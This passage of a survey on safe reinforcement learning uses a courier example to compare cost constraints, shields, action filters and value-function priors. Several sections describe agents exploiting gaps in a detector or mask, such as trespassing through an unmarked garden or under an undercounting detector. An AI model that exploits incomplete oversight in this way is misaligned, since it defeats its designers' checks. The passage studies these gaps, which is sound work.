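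The Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier after violations have occurred, whereas constrained policy optimization (CPO) takes the cost limit into account in every update. Achiam and colleagues start from a feasible policy and consider only new policies close to the current one, since data from the current policy gives little information about very different behaviour. A new policy counts as close if its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most δ. Among the close policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated task return.

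The estimates can be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400, while an agent that violated the norm at every step would have a discounted total of only 100. The theorem shows that small enough updates are safe, but at ordinary settings it may guarantee nothing.

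The working algorithm also only approximates the update in the theorem. This may be why *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, although Achiam and colleagues say it guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints throughout training. A later variant, in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), projects the policy back within the constraints, so that each update has a solution.

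### Whether a constraint is only a tuned penalty

One might object that a constraint is a reward term whose weight a program has tuned, since the Lagrangian is a penalised reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) give this objection a precise basis in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They prove strong duality, meaning that the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian equals the best feasible return, as it did at 8.5 for the courier. The proof requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that at least one policy satisfy the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). Any mixture of two policies' visit counts is the visit count of some third policy, so the best return is a concave function of the limits, and this makes the bound equal the best return. Constraints and weights therefore produce the same set of trade-offs.

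Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. In a finite environment, strong duality still holds if a feasible policy exists, because the problem is then a linear programme. This gives the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. In the courier example, when no trespass is allowed, any multiplier above 3 keeps the courier on the road.

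So the objection is correct about the best achievable return but wrong about policies. At λ = 3 the garden, the road and every mixture of them have the same penalised score, so maximising that score does not ensure that the courier crosses on exactly half its days. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a starker example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible of the rest at a base. With fixed weights, the agent either stays at one site forever or returns to the base as often as it can, and neither policy meets the requirements. If all three places are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the weights do not distinguish the right policy from the others.

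Strong duality also needs policies that can mix. Suppose the courier must use the same route every day and can choose the third route, the strip, which has a return of 8 and half a violation. With a limit of 0.5, the strip is the best choice, but the Lagrangian bound is still 8.5 and no weight selects the strip. Paternain and colleagues show that a neural network flexible enough to approximate any policy leaves only a small gap, but they concede that most networks in the literature aren't that flexible. Uncertainty about the environment can also open a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

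Penalties and constraints also differ in practice, because a constraint keeps the number of violations fixed by adjusting the penalty, while a fixed penalty lets the number vary. If roadworks reduce the road's return from 7 to 4, a courier with a fixed penalty of 3.1 starts crossing the garden every day. Under the constraint, λ rises to 6 and the courier still crosses on half its days, now averaging 7. Once λ stops adjusting, this protection ends and the courier behaves as if its designers had chosen the weight by hand.

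People can also debate a limit of 0.5 violations a day without knowing the courier's rewards, but they can't do this with a weight of 3. If costs are discounted at 0.99 a step, though, a violation after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 violations, so the limit is stricter about early violations than late ones. The limit also applies only to reported violations. If a detector catches a quarter of trespasses, it reports 0.25 a day from a courier that crosses the garden every day, so the constraint appears satisfied and λ falls to zero. With the same detector, a penalty would still have made crossing the garden less rewarding.

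### On average, with high probability, or every time

Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways to state a safety constraint. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average, a probability or every run, and whether it applies to a total or to each step. The three-route courier example shows how much the choice of constraint matters. In each row below, the limit is 0.5 violations a day.

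| What the limit requires | Best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| The average day is within the limit | Garden and road on half the days each | 8.5 |
| At least 95% of days are within the limit | Garden on 5% of days, strip on the rest | 8.1 |
| Every day is within the limit | Strip every day | 8 |

Only the limit on every day makes the courier always take the strip. It lowers the return by half a point compared with the average limit, which fits Wachi and colleagues' observation that stricter kinds of constraint usually reduce task performance.

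An average limit can replace a high-probability one, because the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number. To keep trespass to at most 5% of days, designers can limit expected violations to 0.05 a day. The converse fails, because a courier that trespasses ten times on 5% of days meets the probability limit but averages 0.5 violations a day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost limit can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. The substitution therefore rules out some acceptable policies. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the substitution anyway, with tightened limits, because an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't impose a probability constraint directly.

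*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely outcomes can vary under a limit on average damage. An agent can go left any number of times before going right, and each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average is limited to 5, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. About one episode in six then has no damage, and about one in seven has more than ten units. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the stricter limit does not reduce expected reward in this example.

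To keep every episode within a total limit, the agent needs to know how much of its budget remains. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit on each step if the step limit is the remaining budget. A courier allowed two trespasses a week would track how many were left and take the road once none remained. As with restraining bolts, this extra memory becomes part of the state. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compares an average limit with a utility that scores each episode separately.

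All of these limits may apply only after training. For each method, Wachi and colleagues record safety during training separately from safety after convergence. Among the methods they list that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Methods with that guarantee usually limit the cost of each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects such limits with planetary exploration and healthcare, where an early mistake may be irreversible. Meeting them during training requires prior knowledge, because a courier that knows nothing about gardens can avoid its first trespass only by luck. An agent that learns offline, from recorded data, commits no new violations during training, but its policy may still commit them in use.

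Constraints can also cover requirements that rewards handle badly. Wachi and colleagues mention a method by Moldovan and Abbeel in which the agent must always be able to return to its safe starting state. This is a modal requirement, a kind that Skalse and Abate found Markov rewards mostly cannot express.

### Constraints taken from moral theories

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) replace the cost limit with a moral principle, which is a test that a whole policy passes or fails. The planner maximises task value among the policies that pass. One version, based on divine command theory, rules out any policy that has a chance of entering forbidden states. Another, based on prima facie duties, assigns penalties for neglecting duties and limits their expected total. A third, based on virtue ethics, permits only actions that match the conduct of moral exemplars. All three have the same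 formal role, but their guarantees differ. The duty-based version constrains only expected cost, so it allows occasional serious neglect, while the version with forbidden states allows no exceptions. Both guarantees depend on an accurate model of the environment, since the planner computes the policy in advance.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) states the constraint in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its formulas can express that an agent ought to reach a goal with probability at least 0.5 while avoiding a pit. One example is a home-care robot that should finish its tasks quickly, but also serve breakfast after the shower on most days and give medication after breakfast except on fasting days. In this logic, an obligation is whatever would hold if the agent acted optimally for some underlying ethical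 reward. The robot therefore maximises task return among ethically optimal policies, and the ethical reward does not have to be written down.

Their algorithm modifies policy improvement, a procedure that goes through the states and switches to a better action wherever it finds one. It starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it calculates how likely the agent is to satisfy the formula if it takes a given action once and then follows the current policy. It discards actions for which this probability is below the required level, then switches to the best of the rest if that raises the task value. Makarova and Abbas claim that this always ends in a compliant policy that no single change of action can improve without breaking the constraint. The algorithm found the best compliant policy in a four-state environment but stopped at an inferior one in a six-state grid. Random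 exploration helped, but for one formula even the best setting found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

The proof assumes that switching to an action that passes the one-step test keeps the policy compliant, which appears to be false. Suppose the courier must deliver its parcel with probability at least 0.9, and its current policy leaves the depot and always delivers. Waiting at the depot passes the test because the current policy would still deliver from there afterwards. But a policy that waits on every visit never delivers. If waiting earns enough reward, the algorithm switches to it and breaks the constraint. Recalculating the probability for the changed policy before accepting it would fix this.

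### Constraints taken from law

The usual cost functions cannot represent every kind of legal rule. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) classifies laws by what a learning agent would need in order to obey them.

| Kind of law | Example | What it requires beyond the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on a state | Staying below 30 miles per hour in town | Usually nothing |
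| Restriction on causing a state | Trading algorithms that create disorderly markets | A model of causes |
| Restriction on a sequence of actions | Careless driving | Memory |
| Sequence of actions that causes a state | Causing death by careless driving | Memory and a model of causes |
| Inchoate offence, which needs no completed harm | Attempted murder | Memory and a forecast of likely outcomes |
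| Offence that depends on intent | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | All of these and a definition of intent |

Most research on safe reinforcement learning concerns the first row. If wind blows the courier over a fence, a cost function based on location records the same violation as if the courier had walked in, though a court would probably treat the cases differently. Memory is the easiest missing element to add, because designers can do so by extending the state, but Ashton warns that a large body of law would make the state very large.

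Intent is harder to express as a cost. Two couriers may push open the same gate, one to make room on the pavement and the other to create an excuse for entering. The event is the same in both cases, so a cost attached to it can't distinguish them. A detector would have to examine the policy and what it is likely to do next, and perhaps the values behind it. Ashton notes that legal practitioners have deliberately not defined intent strictly. He also points out that some offences depend on what was objectively foreseeable, so a poor model of the world doesn't excuse an agent in those cases.

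A numerical limit is also an odd way to express most criminal laws, because they forbid every offence. An agent that averages 0.5 offences a day still breaks the law, so for such laws the constraint has to hold every time.

### When no policy satisfies every constraint

When norms conflict, there may be no feasible policy. Suppose the courier must deliver medicine every day and must never trespass, but the only way to the patient is through the garden. The algorithm has one multiplier for trespass and one for missed deliveries, each with a limit of zero. Every delivery raises the trespass multiplier and every missed delivery raises the other, so neither ever falls. Infeasibility also corresponds to an infinite multiplier in the analysis by Paternain and colleagues.

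As the multipliers grow, the courier delivers until the trespass multiplier is high enough, and then switches between delivering and staying at home. If the two multipliers have equal step sizes, it delivers on half its days in the long run. If the step size for trespass is three times as large, it delivers on a quarter of them. The step sizes, which nobody chose for moral reasons, therefore determine how often the patient gets the medicine. Capping the multipliers, as the Craftax study does with its single one, stops their growth, but the caps then determine how often the courier delivers.

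It is better to detect the conflict before training. A planner with a model of the environment can do this by establishing that no policy passes the moral test. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm first calculates the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. If that probability is too low, no policy complies, and somebody has to relax a limit or decide which norm matters more. Ashton suggests that an agent subject to many laws may need an ordering among them for this purpose.

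Lexicographic priority is the strictest such ordering. The agent first minimises violations of the most important norm, then minimises violations of the next norm among the policies that tie, and so on. It maximises task return only among the policies that remain. In a finite environment this always yields a policy, even if every policy breaks some norm. The courier never delivers the medicine if avoiding trespass ranks first, and trespasses every day if delivery ranks first.

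Strict priority can also require the agent to give up a lot of return for a tiny reduction in risk. If the road carried a 2% risk of accidental trespass and a detour with a return of 1 carried a 1.9% risk, the courier would have to take the detour and lose 6 points of return to avoid one trespass in a thousand trips. A threshold removes this problem by having the agent treat all policies with a risk below, say, 3% as equally good on the norm and choose among them by task return. When some policy meets the threshold, this is the same as an ordinary cost constraint. When none does, the agent minimises violations, whereas the constraint alone does not specify what to do.

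## Formal results on action masks and policy filters

An action mask removes an agent's opportunity to break a norm, whereas a cost constraint only limits how often the agent breaks it. If a mask deletes the garden from the courier's choices at the fork, the courier takes the road, earns 7 and never trespasses, so its designers don't need to set a penalty or a limit.

A mask that checks only the next action can let the agent reach a position where it cannot avoid a violation. For example, the courier might enter a narrow lane where it cannot turn round and the only way out is through the garden. Entering the lane breaks no norm, but the mask has to block it too, so somebody has to work out in advance which harmless-looking actions lead to a violation.

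### Constructing a shield

Engineers can build a shield that does this by computing it from a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a five-step construction.

1. The designer writes the norm as a formula in temporal logic. The courier's is □¬trespass, which means "at every step, no trespass".
2. A program converts the formula into an automaton, as with a restraining bolt. The courier's automaton has two states, "no violation" and "violation", and nothing leads out of "violation".
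3. Engineers write an abstract model of the environment, a finite description of what could happen after each action. It leaves out whatever the norm doesn't depend on, such as the parcel's weight, and it needs no probabilities.
4. A program combines the automaton and the model into a game with the environment as the agent's opponent. It starts with every state that involves no violation, then removes any state where the opponent could leave the agent without an action that stays within the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens.
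5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead to the winning region.

For the courier, the first pass removes the lane because its only exit is the garden. The fork stays because the road leads safely to the house. The shield therefore permits only the road at the fork.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. The 93-litre limit was computed from a game with 602 states rather than written into the specification.

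### What the guarantee rests on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run of a shielded agent satisfies the formula, during both training and use, however little the agent has learned. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove.

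The guarantee depends on four conditions. One is that the model must be sound, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count the game as won once the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, every action counts as leading to the winning region, so the shield permits them all. This is logically reasonable, but engineers building a robot would probably want it to stop and call for help instead.

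The labels the shield receives, such as "at the fork" or "on private land", must also be correct. A faulty position sensor can make them false. The formula must cover everything the norm forbids, because the proof applies only to the formula. Finally, the agent must start in the winning region. It then always has at least one permitted action, because every state in the region has an action that keeps the agent in the region.

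The norm must also be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Never trespass" qualifies, but "deliver the medicine eventually" does not, because however long the courier delays, it could still deliver later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. Dargasz's design for a delivery robot on a bridge handles the two kinds of duty separately. Shielding can stop the robot from pushing people into the water, while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

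### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both provide the same safety guarantee, but the agent learns different things under each.

When a shield replaces an action, designers must decide what the agent should learn about the action it requested. If the courier requests the garden and the shield sends it down the road, the courier earns a reward of 7. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either crediting that reward to the requested action or punishing the request. The table shows what a courier that values the road at 7 learns under each arrangement if the punishment is 1.

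| Arrangement | Learned value of the garden | Choice if the shield is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, initial estimate 0 | 0, never updated | Road |
| Mask, initial estimate 20 | 20, never updated | Garden |
| Replacement, reward credited to the request | 7 | Either |
| Replacement, request punished | −1 | Road |

A courier that never trespassed in training may therefore start to do so once the shield is off. In a neural network, the value of an untried action is harder to predict because it depends on what the network has learned about other actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that switching the shield off suddenly leaves the agent too reliant on it. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent sometimes experiences the bad results of forbidden actions. This method is suitable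 only where occasional violations are tolerable.

Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when an external component replaces an agent's action, the agent doesn't learn of the replacement, and the reward it observes doesn't match the action it selected. A mask inside the agent's selection step avoids this mismatch, but engineers need access to the agent's internals to install one. Post-posed shields don't require that access, so engineers can also use them as post-hoc filters on a fully trained agent.

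### Adding a filter after training

A courier trained under a mask trains only on the road and learns that route well. A courier trained without one learns to cross the garden, and a filter added later may block that route when the courier hasn't learned another. If the filter checks only the next action, the courier drives down the lane every day and gets stuck at the gate. If the filter looks ahead and turns the courier away at the fork, the courier has to use a road it has rarely tried. On a road with three junctions and two exits at each, a courier that chooses at random takes the right exit every time on only one trip in eight. The filter prevents every trespass, but the task return falls well below 7.

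A soft filter changes the agent's action probabilities without forbidding anything. Suppose the trained courier chooses the garden with probability 0.9 and the filter's own distribution gives it 0.05. Averaging the two equally gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

so the courier still trespasses on nearly half its trips. Even a filter that gave the garden a probability of zero would leave it at 45%. To bring trespass down to 10% with the original filter, designers would have to give the filter about 94% of the weight. Test-time policy shaping, a method for steering trained agents, uses this kind of averaging.

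Multiplying the probabilities is stricter. The garden gets 0.9 × 0.05 and the road 0.1 × 0.95, which rescale to 32% and 68%. A zero from the filter now removes an action, so an ordinary mask is the special case where every score is 0 or 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes a similar approach, using noisy sensor readings to turn the agent's policy into a safer one. This approach suits a courier that is only 80% sure a plot is private. But the courier can still take an action with a small positive score, and over many trips it eventually will.

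### Shields that allow some risk

An exact shield blocks every action from which a violation may become unavoidable. If the wind might blow the courier over the fence on either route, the shield has nothing to permit. The same gust left ethical embedding without an ethical policy. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. Let v(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a later violation once the agent has taken action a. Their shield permits a if

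δ·v(a) ≤ the smallest v among the available actions

where δ is between 0 and 1. If the risk is 2% on the road, 3% on the strip and 100% in the garden, a δ of 0.5 permits anything up to 4%, so the courier may use the road or the strip.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has something to do. But a relative test doesn't limit the absolute risk. If a storm raises the road's risk to 60%, a δ of 0.5 permits even the garden, where the risk is 100%, because half of that is less than 60%. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers a fixed limit on risk, with the safest action allowed when no action meets it. It calculates risk only over a limited number of future steps, because the probability of a violation over an unlimited future is often 1.

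Small risks can also add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example where even the safest policy has a 10% chance of a bad outcome, and two optional actions each add another 10% chance of an immediate bad outcome. With δ at 0.5, Jansen's shield permits both actions because each alone raises the risk only from 10% to 19%, but an agent that takes both has a 27% risk.

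An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. Exact shields can do both, but Heck and colleagues also prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can.

Suppose a coin toss sends the courier to the north or south of town each day, and the courier may trespass on at most half its days. A policy of trespassing only in the north or only in the south is within the limit, but a policy of trespassing in both is not. When the courier is about to enter a northern garden, the shield has no information about what the courier would have done in the south. If the shield permits trespass on both sides, it allows an unsafe policy. If it blocks trespass in the north, it interferes with a courier that would have behaved well in the south.

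Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield permits actions until the risk taken on the observed path is too high. It never interferes with a safe policy but may permit an unsafe one. A pessimistic shield treats every unobserved path as the worst case. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted only what a classical shield would. They also build safe shields from logged cases, adding one permission at a time as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The result depends strongly on the order of the cases, which is a poor basis for deciding whose garden the courier may cross. If the log began with a northern garden, for example, the shield would permit trespass in the north and protect the south.

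### Shields for environments that nobody has modelled

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. Before each action, the agent divides a risk budget among the possible outcomes, and the shield then enforces that plan. The courier, for example, could allot a 100% chance of trespass to the north and 0% to the south, which averages 50%. They prove that every policy the shield admits is safe and, under further assumptions, that an agent using the shield can do nearly as well as the best safe policy.

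Their shield also works when engineers don't know the transition probabilities. It uses sampled data to estimate a range for each probability, then uses the worst value in that range. If the courier has made 100 trips by road without an accidental trespass, a 95% interval for the risk runs from 0 to 3.6%. A shield that must keep the risk below 1% can't permit the road yet, and would need about 370 trips without a trespass. A shield based on the observed frequency would set the risk at zero after the first trip.

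In three simulated environments, shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level when data were limited. The worst-case shields met it, but with too little data Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sometimes couldn't construct one. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes per run, averaged over three runs. That is too few to confirm a small risk, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. Their procedure also samples every action in every state, including the harmful ones, so it needs a simulator or suitable past data.

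Other recent methods replace the model with learned estimates. *ProSh* (2025) uses a critic to estimate risk, and its safety guarantee depends on that critic's accuracy. Its theory covers only deterministic environments, and it has no safety margin for early training, when the critic is likely to be poor, though the paper suggests this as future work. *RECREG* (2026) learns a backup policy that maximises the chance of staying safe and uses it to replace risky actions. One version estimates transition probabilities and checks a limited number of steps ahead, with statistical guarantees. The other learns a safety critic directly and is guaranteed to converge, so the critic eventually becomes accurate but may still be wrong early on. A learned critic that can block actions is more like an ethical critic with a threshold than like the original shield.

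Software has also made the original method easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a grid-world simulation with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This works because the simulation's code fully determines what can happen. No such code exists for the real streets a courier travels, so somebody still has to establish that a model of them is sound.

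### When the mask permits nothing

If roadworks close the road, the mask still forbids the garden and the courier has no action left. With an exact shield, the outcome depends on the model:

- If the model includes closures and the courier has no option to wait, the starting point lies outside the winning region, so the designers discover the problem before training.
- If the courier can wait, the shield permits waiting, and the parcel stays undelivered for as long as the road is closed.
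- If the model rules closures out, the courier's failed attempt to use the road contradicts the model, and the shield then permits the garden.

Designers usually add a fallback for when no action is safe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy, while Jansen and colleagues use the safest action. But in moral cases the choice of fallback can settle a conflict between norms. When the courier carries medicine, waiting breaks one norm and crossing the garden breaks the other. A list of permitted actions can't express which norm matters more.

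Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, handle conflicts between norms by ranking them in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming where a solver finds consistent sets of conclusions. Each norm has a level and a weight. Levels have lexicographic priority, meaning that a norm outweighs any number of norms at lower levels. In their version of Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but then their child has an emergency. Helping the child is at level 3 and the dinner is at level 2, so the parent helps the child. Weights allow trade-offs within a level, so three lesser duties can together count as much as one greater duty.

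Some duties arise only after a violation, such as the courier's duty to ring the owner's bell. Once the wind has blown the courier over the fence, the formula □¬trespass is false whatever the courier does next, so it can't guide the courier. The rule "never trespass without ringing the bell afterwards" would let the courier cross the garden every day as long as it rings each time, and it will do so if ringing lowers its reward by less than 3.

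Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a cottage whose rules forbid fences but require any fence to be white. If designers treat the second rule as an exception to the first, white fences become acceptable, though they are still undesirable under the rules. Hatschka and colleagues therefore keep the prohibition and add a separate constraint that applies once somebody has broken it. They use this kind of program as a shield for a Pac-man agent with ethical rules, and compare it with earlier work on a normative supervisor.

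With ranking, the program can no longer guarantee that the agent commits no violations, only that any violation is the least serious one available. If the program compares only the next actions, it can also overlook their consequences. It would let the agent enter the lane, which breaks no norm, even though every action available at the far end is a violation.

### Harms that the detector misses

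Minimal interference keeps the shield from obstructing the task unnecessarily, but it also permits every harmful action that the formula doesn't cover. Suppose the courier can cross any of four private gardens, each with a task return of 10, but its map marks only three as private. The mask prevents no trespasses, because the courier learns to cross the fourth garden on every trip. Training makes the gap in the map matter more, because it steers the courier towards any profitable route that the mask leaves open.

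The mask has a similar gap at the gate. It blocks the courier when the gate is closed but lets it push the gate open, so the courier pushes, enters and receives almost 10 in reward.

Adding a penalty can help because its detector can use later evidence, such as an owner's complaint about a route. Designers can also reverse the default and permit only actions they know are harmless. Gaps in their knowledge then lead to missed deliveries rather than trespasses.

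### Safety in the agent or in the machinery around it

One could object that a shielded agent isn't itself safe. A courier that chooses the garden every day but is sent by the road instead has the same record as one that prefers the road, but the two would behave differently if the shield failed or somebody removed it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence on the shield. With a post-posed shield, the agent needn't know that the shield exists, and the shield has to stay on after training.

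The main reply is that engineers can check a separate shield more easily than a neural network. The shield's proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it still holds if they replace the agent. The shield's model of the environment can also be small. In the experiments by Jansen and colleagues, the part of the environment relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

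A separate shield is also easier to change. If a new law lets anyone walk across private land, designers can replace the formula without undoing a learned aversion to gardens. The courier would still need more training to use garden routes, because the old shield kept it from learning any. A stricter law would force the courier onto routes it has never practised.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) offers some experimental support for the reply. In cart-pole, a standard task where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the learned policy was perfectly safe in the original setting. When the researchers lengthened the task, its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. However, the shielded version earned less reward in the original setting. The longer task left the physics unchanged,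 so the experiment tested a learned policy outside its training conditions but did not test a shield with a wrong model.

Designers can use a shield and also train the agent to act safely. If the courier loses a point each time the shield overrules its request, it learns to prefer the road, and the shield still stops it when it makes a mistake.

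## Formal results on value-function priors and ethical critics

A shield overrides an agent's choice regardless of the Q values the agent has learned. Since many agents choose actions by comparing Q values, designers can instead change those values. They can bias them at the start of training, subtract a penalty from them at each choice, or train a second set for ethics. Researchers have called both the starting bias and the penalty a "prior", but learning overwrites only the starting bias.

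### Starting values that learning overwrites

The courier's designers might set the initial value estimates to 7 for the road, which is its true value, and 5 for the garden, whose true value is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each garden crossing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n crossings the garden's estimate is 10 − 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Garden crossings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
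| Estimated value | 5 | 5.50 | 5.95 | 6.36 | 6.72 | 7.05 |

After the fifth crossing, the courier values the garden above the road and trespasses on every trip except when it explores. If it picks a route at random on one trip in ten, it tries the garden on about one trip in twenty, so the prior lasts for about 100 trips. A stronger prior doesn't help much. Starting the garden's value at −100 only raises the number of crossings needed from five to 35, because each crossing removes a fixed fraction of the error.

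The prior persists if the courier never explores or if engineers stop training early, because in both cases the courier has had little experience of the garden. The same lack of experience would preserve a mistaken prior against using a public footpath.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, dating from 2003) relates starting values to potential-based shaping, the extra reward that cancels out over an episode. The note compares two Q-learners. One starts with values Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Given the same experiences, both make the same changes to their values. The proof uses induction. If the changes have matched so far, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's next error term. The second learner's error term contains the same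 expression because its estimate for the next state includes Φ(s′) and its old estimate includes Φ(s). The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between Q values gives both learners the same choice probabilities.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equality unrealistically strict, since they include an identical sequence of samples. This objection is weak for learners that store values in a table, because the two learners being compared choose actions with the same probabilities after the same history, and so produce any given history with the same probability. The objection is stronger for neural networks, which have no table entries to set. Wiewiora himself suggests that shaping may keep some advantage when states are continuous.

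The theorem doesn't directly cover the courier's prior, which lowers the initial value of only one action at the fork. But tabular Q-learning converges to the same values from any starting point if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls suitably, so the effect of this prior disappears too.

Pessimistic initial values can also slow learning of the task. Wiewiora cites results showing that an agent searching for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions if its values start too low, but only polynomial time in deterministic environments if they start optimistic. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that an agent's ability to exploit a shaping reward depends entirely on its initial Q-values.

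### A penalty at every choice

An action-value penalty leaves the learned values alone and changes the comparison between them:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ·1[h(s,a) > τ]

Here h is a harm score, τ a threshold and λ the size of the deduction. The bracket equals 1 if h exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used this rule for agents that play text adventure games. Their harm score comes from a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. They describe the method as a prior on the Q values and set λ at 10, which they say effectively bans the flagged actions.

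Unlike a biased starting value, the deduction doesn't fade as the agent learns. With λ at 5, the courier compares 10 − 5 with 7 and takes the road. It makes the same comparison after a thousand crossings, because the table still holds 10 and the rule still deducts 5. The deduction also works from the first trip, unlike a reward term.

How closely the penalty approximates a ban depends on how the agent chooses actions. The game-playing agents sample actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their Q values. A courier that chose this way would still cross the garden on 12% of trips with λ at 5, and on about one trip in 1,100 with λ at 10. As with a reward term, the penalty must also exceed what the agent gains by breaking the norm.

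Hendrycks and colleagues also tried multiplying λ by the raw harm score, without a threshold. Small errors in the score then affect every comparison. If the score is 0.4 for the road and 0 for the garden, a λ of 10 takes 4 points off the road, which is the harmless route. The threshold removes this noise but causes false alarms. They set the threshold so that about 10% of harmless actions would count as immoral.

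The penalty is short-sighted if the harm score covers only the present action, like a mask that checks only the next action. Here the language model receives a sentence that describes only the action, such as "I open the gate", and not the situation or what follows. "I turn into the lane" therefore sounds harmless, even when the lane's only exit is the garden. At the far end of the lane, the rule deducts λ from every action, so no value of λ prevents the trespass. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a reward term has the advantage of accounting for an action's consequences.

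*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula from a later agent with an "artificial conscience". That agent's harm score also takes the situation as an input, so it can distinguish entering a garden with permission from entering without it. The score still does not reflect the danger of the lane unless someone trained it to count later events.

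### Why adding ethical values changes nothing

An ethical critic can learn to account for later events by estimating Q_E(s,a), the expected total of ethical rewards and penalties if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. With a penalty of 1 per trespass, the critic learns a value of −1 for turning into the lane, because the agent always enters the garden afterwards.

A natural next step is to choose the action with the highest Q_T + w·Q_E, where Q_T is the task value. This sounds like a new placement but is a reward term in another form. For any fixed policy π, expectations add, so

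Q_T(s,a) + w·Q_E(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ r_T] + w·E[Σ γᵗ r_E] = E[Σ γᵗ (r_T + w·r_E)]

The right-hand side is the Q value that a single critic would assign to the same policy under the summed reward. The two agents therefore rank actions identically in every state. If both switch to the highest-ranked action in each state and break ties the same way, they move to the same new policy, and they continue to match until neither can improve.

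The equality also holds during learning with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates from the action the agent actually takes next, a′. Adding the task update to w times the ethical update gives

(r_T + w·r_E) + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), where Q = Q_T + w·Q_E

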